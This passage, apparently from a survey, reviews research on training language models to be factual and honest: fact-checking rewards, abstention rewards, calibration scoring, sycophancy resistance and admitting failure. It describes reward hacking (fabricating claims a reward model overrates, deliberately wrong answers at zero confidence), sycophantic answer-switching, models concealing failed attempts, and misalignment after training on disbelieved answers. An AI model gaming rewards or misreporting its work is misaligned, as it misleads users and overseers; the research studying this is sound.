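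A variant that needed no reference text turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. This raised Llama-2-7B's precision to 84.6% on biographies and 70.4% on medical questions, which was lower than with the Wikipedia-based version but higher than with preference tuning.

### Why training on better facts can backfire

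*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on more accurate biographies, written with retrieval, made the model less accurate. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The base model's biographies had a precision of 55.4% with retrieval and 39.1% without it. After supervised fine-tuning on the biographies written with retrieval, the model's precision was only 35.7% when it wrote from memory, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those written without it.

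The difference was much larger with DPO. When the chosen answers were the retrieval-backed biographies and the rejected ones were the model's own, precision fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography. When both came from the model's own output, selected using FActScore, precision was 41.6%, with 20.7 false claims per biography.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieval-backed answers contained facts the model did not know. In their view, fine-tuning taught the model to include details of that kind without teaching it most of the facts, so it made details up when it answered without retrieval.

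Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this explanation into a testable prediction. They call a training example unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the pre-trained model lacks. The model has little to connect such a question with its answer, but it can still reduce its total loss by learning one pattern of response that fits all the unfamiliar examples reasonably well:

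P* = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here P is a distribution over responses that ignores the question, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on P* whenever a new question was also unfamiliar.

Their experiments with Llama-2-7B support this. When the researchers labeled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model learned to answer other unfamiliar questions the same way. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model abstained as often on questions it could have answered as on unfamiliar ones.

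The same rule held in reinforcement learning. In a multiple-choice test, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0.

A reward model can also misjudge unfamiliar claims. FActScore was too slow to score every answer during reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a score of 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Including a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. They trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which has much knowledge that Llama-2-7B lacks. Unfamiliar claims in those answers often had high scores. The reward model went on to overestimate unfamiliar claims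 in general, so a model trained on its scores can earn reward by making things up.

The researchers' solution was what they call a conservative reward model, trained on answers from the same pre-trained model it was built from. That model is usually wrong when it writes about something it doesn't know, so unfamiliar claims in the training data mostly have low scores. The researchers then trained models to write biographies and plot summaries. Those trained with the conservative reward model stated about as many true facts as those trained with the other reward model, and far fewer false ones.

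FLAME applies the same lesson to a general assistant, Llama-2-70B. The model first sorts requests into those that call for facts and those that don't, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers sampled from the pre-trained model for factual requests and human-written answers for the rest. FLAME then applies DPO to two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by instruction following and the other by a separate factuality reward.

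FLAME raised precision on biographies from 42.3% to 47.9%, compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its answers were no less helpful, winning 51.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a strong language model judges replies to everyday requests. Ordinary DPO had raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0 as answers became more detailed. FLAME reduced that number to 28.5, which was still more than the 25.9 true claims per biography.

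### Scoring new answers during training

In both of these DPO methods, researchers collect the pairs once, before training begins. As the model changes, the pairs represent its current mistakes less and less well. Online reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring new answers at every step, but it needs a fast checker and a reward that the model can't easily exploit.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe such a system, built at Meta to improve reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers train these models mainly on mathematics and code, and the benefits don't seem to carry over to factual accuracy. Across six benchmarks of long answers, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, about 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training.

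Their checker, VeriScore, extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and compares them with Google search results. The original version took about two minutes per answer. By checking many claims in parallel, the researchers reduced this to less than five seconds. The reward for a properly formatted answer is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count.

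The first term is close to factual precision. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also means that an answer with a single claim scores 0.5 if the claim is true, while an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 0.91. Adding a claim raises this term on average only if the claim's probability of being true exceeds the term's current value. A model that has made ten true claims and no false ones should therefore add an eleventh only if it is more than 91% likely to be true.

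The second term rewards detail, but each further true claim adds less than the one before. Compare a short answer in which 10 of 10 claims are true with a longer one in which 30 of 40 are true:

| Term | 10 of 10 true | 30 of 40 true |
|---|---|---|
| F / (T + 1) | 0.909 | 0.732 |
| log(1 + F) | 2.398 | 3.434 |

The longer answer loses 0.177 on the first term and gains 1.036 · λ on the second, so its combined score on the two terms is higher when λ exceeds about 0.17. Choosing λ means deciding whether 20 more true claims are worth 10 false ones.

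Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The short answer would have scored higher on these two terms with all three, but by only 0.07 when the value was 0.1. Since μ was also 0.1, the longer answer would have scored higher overall if it beat the reference answer and the short one did not.

The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on examples of factual reasoning and then applied GRPO to about 4,000 prompts. The model's hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. With λ at 0.1, answers contained 44.2 supported claims at nearly the same precision, but GPT-4o preferred them only 45.7% of the time.

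DPO with the same checker reached a precision of 67.8%, against 68.1% for GRPO, so online training did not account for most of this improvement. However, the DPO model's answers were much less popular than the GRPO model's, winning only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model's. GRPO with only the first term of the reward won 43.5%, so about two-thirds of GRPO's gain in popularity over DPO came from adding the quality judge rather than from training online.

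This study did not include human checks like those of Tian and colleagues. Its final evaluation used the original VeriScore with different underlying models, which reduces but does not remove the risk that training had fitted the checker's quirks.

### Giving no credit to an answer with an error

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University proposed a simpler reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call it Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. It works in three steps:

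1. Retrieval: before training, the researchers search the web for each prompt, using a reference answer as the query, and store up to ten pages. When the model writes an answer, a keyword search selects the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
2. Contradiction check: another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together and looks for conflicts between the answer and the passages.
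3. Scoring: the answer earns 0 if the checker finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

VeriScore and Binary RAR make different mistakes because VeriScore looks for evidence that supports a claim, while Binary RAR looks for evidence that contradicts it. If the search misses the evidence for an obscure but true claim, VeriScore penalizes the answer and Binary RAR does not. Binary RAR also fails to penalize an obscure false claim if none of the stored pages mentions it.

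The exact solution given earlier suggests why an all-or-nothing score might do little damage to a model's other abilities. With only two possible scores, ideal training makes failing answers rarer and multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so passing answers keep their relative probabilities. A continuous score also shifts probability among acceptable answers, towards whatever style the checker rates slightly higher.

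The score still favors shorter answers. If each claim in an answer has an independent 98% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45%. GRPO also gets no training signal from a prompt if all the sampled answers pass or all fail.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with three rewards. In the table, long-form error is the share of claims in biographies and other descriptive answers that the evidence did not support. Short-answer error is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it could say "I don't know". All figures are percentages.

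| Reward | Long-form error | Short-answer error | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| General quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The general quality judge is a language model that rates answers from 0 to 10. Rewarding high ratings from this judge slightly increased error in long answers, while both factuality rewards cut it by about a third or more. This suggests that rewarding general quality does not by itself make long answers more accurate, which supports the main argument for factuality rewards.

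Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only 3.1 points in long answers, though by 9.2 points for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, where VeriScore lowered the model's score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR barely changed it. But this version of VeriScore lacked the quality term that Meta's researchers had found necessary to keep answers useful. The experiment therefore shows that Binary RAR works better than a continuous factuality score alone, but not whether it works better than Meta's full reward.

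Much of the improvement came from the model saying less. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short-answer questions, the model learned to abstain, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and receives the same reward as a correct answer. It abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure people and things. Wrong answers fell from about 71 to 27 per 100 questions, and correct ones from about 20 to 18. When required to answer every question, the model was 20.6% accurate, compared with 20.2% before training. Training therefore barely changed how many questions it could answer correctly, but made it better at withholding answers that were likely to be wrong.

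For the flu request, Binary RAR would penalise fluent agreement because medical pages contradict it. The correction, the vague hedge and the abstention would probably all score 1, so which one the model gives would depend mostly on how it tended to respond before training.

### Specifying what an answer should cover

A reward could favour the correction over the hedge if it included a list of what a good answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, call this list a rubric and use a separate one for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a rubric, and a third model merges the drafts into required and optional points. For the flu request, a required point might be that antibiotics do not act on viruses, and an optional one might be which symptoms to mention to the doctor.

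The coverage score, C, gives priority to the required points:

- If any required point is missing, C = 0.8 × the share of required points covered.
- If none is missing, C = 0.8 + 0.2 × the share of optional points covered.

An answer with three of four required points therefore scores 0.6, however many optional points it includes. (If the rubric has no optional points, a complete answer scores 0.8.)

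The researchers combined coverage with a support score, G, which is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than Binary RAR, because a sentence can fail without contradicting anything. Their preferred reward is

R = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W

where W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, using this reward and several others. The table gives the share of answers that were fully supported, the average coverage score, and how often the model's creative writing beat a fixed opponent's, all as percentages.

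| Reward | Fully supported | Coverage | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4 | 45.9 | 20.8 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 37.6 |
| Combined | 27.3 | 49.9 | 29.2 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question called for, and creative writing got worse. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effects. The combined reward improved all three measures, although its gain in support was less than a third of the gain from rewarding support alone. The combined reward did better on a second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, where fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%.

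Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the combination as soft, but its weights still give support priority. An answer with an unsupported sentence can earn at most 0.5, and a fully supported answer never earns less than that. The combined reward differs from a support-only reward on prompts where every sampled answer has an unsupported sentence. A support-only reward would give all of those answers 0, leaving no training signal for GRPO, while the combined reward gives higher scores to the ones that cover more. Almost four-fifths of Qwen3-4B's answers had at least one unsupported sentence before training, so such prompts were probably common.

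The losses under the support-only reward seem to conflict with Binary RAR's stable AlpacaEval score. One possible reason is that requiring support forces a model to say little where the documents contain little information, while a contradiction check does not. The two teams also used different tests, and Chen, Asai and colleagues did not measure coverage against a rubric. Comparing the two rewards on the same model would help explain the difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested an adapted version of Meta's reward, in which they replaced the precision term with the all-or-nothing support score. It raised support to 30.8% but lowered coverage to 41.8%. Because of that replacement, the result provides little evidence about the original reward.

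Rubrics do not supply facts that a model lacks. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, about 10% were fully supported before training and almost none were afterwards, whichever reward the researchers used. Another limitation is that models write the rubrics, and any point they leave out earns no coverage credit, however useful it is to the person asking.

### Rewarding individual sentences

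A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence was wrong. Some methods therefore reward each sentence separately, usually by having another language model check it, which is expensive when training involves many thousands of sentences. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, replace this check with a word count. Their method, CorVer, uses a small model to pick out the subject and object of each sentence, then counts how often the words for both appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence's reward depends on the count:

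| Times found together | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

Training adds this reward to the tokens of that sentence. Every token also receives a reward for the whole response, based on its format and whether the final answer matches a known correct one.

The count is a much weaker test than a fact-check because CorVer ignores the relation between subject and object. "Antibiotics cure flu" and "antibiotics do not cure flu" would get much the same reward. The method works only because the count correlates with correctness. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

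The known answers make up for some of this weakness. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 57.8% before training and 66.2% after training with CorVer. It reached only 59.6% when trained without the word counts and 59.0% when trained without the reward for correct answers. Averaging the sentence rewards over the whole response gave 63.5%, so attaching them to particular sentences helps.

Fan and colleagues compared CorVer with four earlier factuality rewards on four models and five sets of questions. CorVer had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations. It raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 32.4% to 37.7%, while the strongest competitor, which checks each sentence with a separate model, reached 34.6%. Training the two Qwen models took an average of less than two hours on one GPU with CorVer and ten hours with that competitor. The comparison did not include Binary RAR or Meta's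 reward, and some of the methods it included were designed for other purposes, such as teaching models when to abstain.

CorVer also depends on questions with short, known answers, so it can't yet train a model to give open-ended advice. It penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. On SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 3.0% to 4.9%, still leaving about 95% of the questions without a correct answer. Binary RAR would reward a model for abstaining on those questions. Which reward is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which can't be determined by checking claims against sources.

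## Rewarding honesty about what the model believes and how sure it is

How much worse a wrong answer is than no answer depends on what the user needs the answer for. A bad guess loses a point in a pub quiz but could do serious harm if it's about a child's dose of medicine. Developers can't judge this for every user or check every claim a model will make. The third position is that they should train a model to report what it represents as true and how likely it is to be right, so that users can decide when to rely on it.

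Most rewards of this kind still need training questions with known answers. Researchers hope that a model that learns to recognise its uncertainty on those questions will also recognise it on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argue that models guess because developers grade them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so the scoring encourages guessing even when nobody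 uses a benchmark directly as a reward.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also explains where false answers come from. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match its training data. Later training can break that match by teaching the model to abstain, but right-or-wrong grading discourages abstaining.

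The remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and an error costs c. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · c

This is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, a developer sets c / (1 + c) equal to t, which gives

c = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model with a 75% chance of being right breaks even on average by answering, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. With an 80% chance it gains 0.2 points on average, and with a 60% chance it loses 0.6. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

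Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, because no single threshold suits every use. They tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

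The same experiment tested a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of scoring into a training reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. When a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, an ordinary right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same, while the three-level reward makes the abstentions more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest, so the model does not learn to abstain on everything.

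The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. They compared the resulting model with one trained using a right-or-wrong reward and another trained by supervised fine-tuning on fixed labels. For the fixed labels, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target whenever all 256 were wrong. All figures are percentages of test questions.

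| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Fixed "I don't know" labels | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-level reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The three-level reward more than halved the number of wrong answers and raised the number of correct ones. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it led to 20.1 fewer wrong answers and 3.7 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. The researchers' truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. This score gives errors and abstentions the same weights as the reward does, so it favours a model trained on that reward. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3% and correct ones from 40.1% to 38.7%, so in that setting the model mostly learned when to abstain.

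Training with the three-level reward carried over to other kinds of question better than training on fixed labels did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on fixed labels abstained on 91.3% of questions and got only 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A reward of −0.5 for abstaining lowers this threshold to 25%, and a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75%. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models with both values. As expected, the model with the higher reward abstained more often (on 33.7% of questions, compared with 15.4%) and got fewer wrong (15.8%, compared with 26.9%).

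Even a small reward for abstaining can have a large effect when a model knows little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a refusal, so answering scores higher on average only when the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, training reduced Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 70.6% of questions to 13.0%, while its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Another model, MiMo-7B, quickly learned to refuse but became more accurate only later, so a developer who stops training early may get a model that is more cautious but no more accurate.

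Each of these models has a single confidence threshold built in, which can't suit both a pub quiz and a question about medicine. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes TruthRL for this and instead trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target it is given.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also answer, state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. Training it to do this requires a reward that is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. Statisticians call such a reward a proper scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome c, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

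penalty = (q − c)²

If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%. Overstating or understating its confidence increases the penalty, to 0.30 if it states 100% and 0.25 if it states 50%.

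The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for being right:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that confidence accurately, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

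Not every proper scoring rule works here. Log loss, which is also common, penalises a confident error without limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average reward of about −0.31, even with accurately stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model maximises its reward by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this failure confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on practical datasets and gives conditions that rule it out.

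Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new questions come from six other datasets.

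| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new questions | Calibration error, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

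The trained model did less well on new questions. Its error of 0.21 was about half the untrained model's, but still too large for someone deciding whether to trust a dose. Damani and colleagues also found that the trained model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

The separate classifier, a second model that read the first one's answers, did almost as well on calibration. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove honesty, since a predictor can estimate how often a model is right without access to what that model represents as true. But that estimate may be all a user needs to decide whether to check an answer.

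### Long answers that are partly reliable

A single confidence figure says little about a biography with 30 claims, some certain and some close to guesses. Refusing to write it would waste the certain ones. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, instead train a reasoning model to label each step of its working as reliable or unreliable and to base its final answer on the reliable steps. They call this calibration-aware generation. The training examples take three steps to build:

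1. A reasoning model writes its working and an answer.
2. VeriScore, the search-based checker used for factuality rewards, scores each step of the working by the share of its claims that the search results support. Steps above a cut-off get the label "reliable" and the rest get "unreliable".
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.

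In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, the average factuality score rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the answers contained nothing beyond the original working and answer. Luo and colleagues fine-tune a model on the labeled working and the rewritten answers, so that it learns to produce both without a search. For smaller models, they add a second stage in which a stronger model trained the same way guides the smaller model on the smaller model's own output. Neither stage uses a reward, but both have the same aim as the confidence rewards.

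On five sets of questions with long answers, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 65.6 to 69.1 after the first stage and 70.6 after the second. Binary RAR left it almost unchanged at 65.8, and a method that abstains on whole questions reduced it to 30.2. The score combines the share and number of supported claims, so it strongly penalises refusals. The lead over Binary RAR was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 71.8 to 68.1.

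VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so part of the gain may reflect what that checker happens to accept. The labels also measure whether search results support a step, not whether the model represents it as true, so the model learns to predict which of its statements would pass a fact-check.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

All of these methods need someone or something to judge the training answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004 to get honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. The method rewards an answer for being more common than the respondents predicted.

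In their version, the respondents are 64 responses sampled from one model. The prompt contains a true-or-false question and a user who pushes one answer. Each response gives its own answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". Its reward is

reward = log( actual share / predicted share ) − prediction error

The actual share is the fraction of the 64 responses that gave the same answer. The predicted share is the geometric mean of all 64 predictions for that answer. The prediction error is the KL divergence between the group's actual answers and this response's own prediction.

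Suppose the user insists that antibiotics cure flu. Of the 64 responses, 60% answer "false", but every response predicts that only 45% will. The first term is log(0.60/0.45), about 0.29, for "false" and log(0.40/0.55), about −0.32, for "true". Every response has the same prediction error, so training makes "false" more likely without using the correct answer.

This reward is based on the idea that people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Someone who enjoyed a film will usually expect more viewers to have enjoyed it than someone who didn't. They should therefore expect the film to be more popular than the average prediction, which includes predictions from people who didn't enjoy it. So the honest answer is the one each person should expect to be more common than people predict on average.

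Similarly, if one sampled response works out that the claim is false, that is evidence that other samples will too. A response that copies the user provides no such evidence, and accurate predictions already allow for some copying. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group, when the predictions are as accurate as the responses allow, copying the user earns a lower average reward than answering honestly. They do not prove that training will therefore reduce sycophancy.

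The method fails when the responses share an error, because the formula contains no term for truth. If 60% of the responses wrongly answered "true" when the group had predicted 45%, the reward would favour that answer as much as if it were correct. The risk is greater than in a survey of independent people, since all 64 responses come from one model and share its misconceptions. If all 64 confidently give the same wrong answer and predict that the others will too, every response receives a reward of 0 and training leaves the error in place.

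The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B and 1,000 questions, 100 of them for testing. Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of test questions when the user stated a view. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A reward based on the correct answers reduced the rate to about 5%, so the method worked about as well without them.

But this result came from a single training run, and the method worked less well on other models. With the same prompt, three of the four others changed their answers slightly more often after training. The fourth improved only after the researchers chose a checkpoint by hand, because the automatic rule had picked one that gave the same answer with and without the user's view. Synthetic examples like those Google's researchers used with PaLM reduced SmolLM3's rate to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute,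 but they require known answers.

Further tests cast doubt on the explanation. Rewarding the model only for accurate predictions, not for its answer, still cut the rate by 13.6 percentage points, which the theory doesn't explain. A related scoring method with a stronger theoretical guarantee of honesty produced no significant improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the benefit comes from giving larger rewards for rarer answers. For now, the results are better evidence that a model can learn to resist pressure without labels than that the theory correctly explains why.

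### Admitting failure

Models also need to be honest about their own work, for example by admitting that an attempt at a task failed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, Stanford and Anthropic, 2026) examines what happens to such admissions when training neither rewards nor penalises them. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report failed attempts at a puzzle in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle.

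Across 20 runs of this training that differed only in random seed, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. On average, the model admitted 63% of its failures after training, compared with 68% before. Reinforcement learning therefore made honesty about failure vary unpredictably between runs rather than consistently reducing it.

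Very small differences caused this. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer split each batch of examples, which affects rounding but not the objective, and the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, ten continuations from the same half-trained model ended with rates between 11% and 88%, although this was the widest spread in eight such tests. A developer who measures honesty in one training run can't assume the next run will behave the same way, even if both solve the same number of problems.

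A further experiment suggests that the cause is the lack of a clear rule. When the training examples included the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined when to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts also made admissions more consistent. With this penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved fewer puzzles, but a 7-billion-parameter one solved slightly more.

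These results support rewarding honesty directly, since the unstable behaviour was one that did not affect the reward. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues proposed doing this through confessions, which give the model a separate, explicitly rewarded channel for reporting its failures. If these reports don't affect the reward for its answer, the model has no incentive to hide a failure. But someone still has to judge whether the confession is true, which is easy for a number puzzle and much harder for medical advice.

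### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

Another argument for rewarding honesty is that training a model to contradict its beliefs may harm its behaviour more widely. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked it unrelated questions and used a grading system to identify misaligned answers, broadly meaning those that showed harmful aims. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and more than 60% after training on the most obviously wrong mathematics. The other three subjects showed a similar pattern, with the model becoming more misaligned the less it had believed the training answers.

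The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers in their own words but still assigned higher probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this mismatch between what a model asserts and what it believes causes the misalignment.

Researchers taught a model a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events in two ways. Some training examples only asserted the false outcome. Others described a coherent world in which it had happened, which made the model more likely to represent it as true. The second kind produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the first kind, misalignment closely tracked how strongly they still believed the true outcome, as measured by a probe of their internal activations.

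This finding suggests a risk in rewarding a model for agreeing with a reference source regardless of what the model believes. Training on a true correction that the model disbelieves might have the same effect as training on a false one, because in both cases the model learns to assert something it represents as false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only false claims that the model disbelieved, not true ones. The two kinds of training example also differed in wording and detail, so belief may not be the only cause. If belief does explain the effect, developers who correct a model should include the reasons and context that make the new fact believable, then check that the model's beliefs have changed as well as its answers.

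### When an honest model is wrong

The main objection to rewarding honesty is that an honest model can be sincerely wrong, like the model that picked up the idea that antibiotics cure flu, or the drug company's assistant in *Truthful AI*. Sincerity doesn't help a patient who relies on such a model. Calibration doesn't solve the problem either, because even if 95% of the claims a model makes with 95% confidence are true, the confidence doesn't show which 5% are false.

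One reply is that factuality rewards don't remove false beliefs very well either. They apply only to claims that a checker can assess, and Binary RAR reduced errors mostly by teaching the model to abstain. Honesty makes the remaining errors easier to deal with. Developers know that an honest model gives a wrong answer because it lacks the right information, so they can supply better data or retrieval. They can't tell whether a sycophantic model giving the same answer needs information or a different reward. Stated confidence also helps people with limited time, who can check claims made with 60% confidence before those made with 95%.

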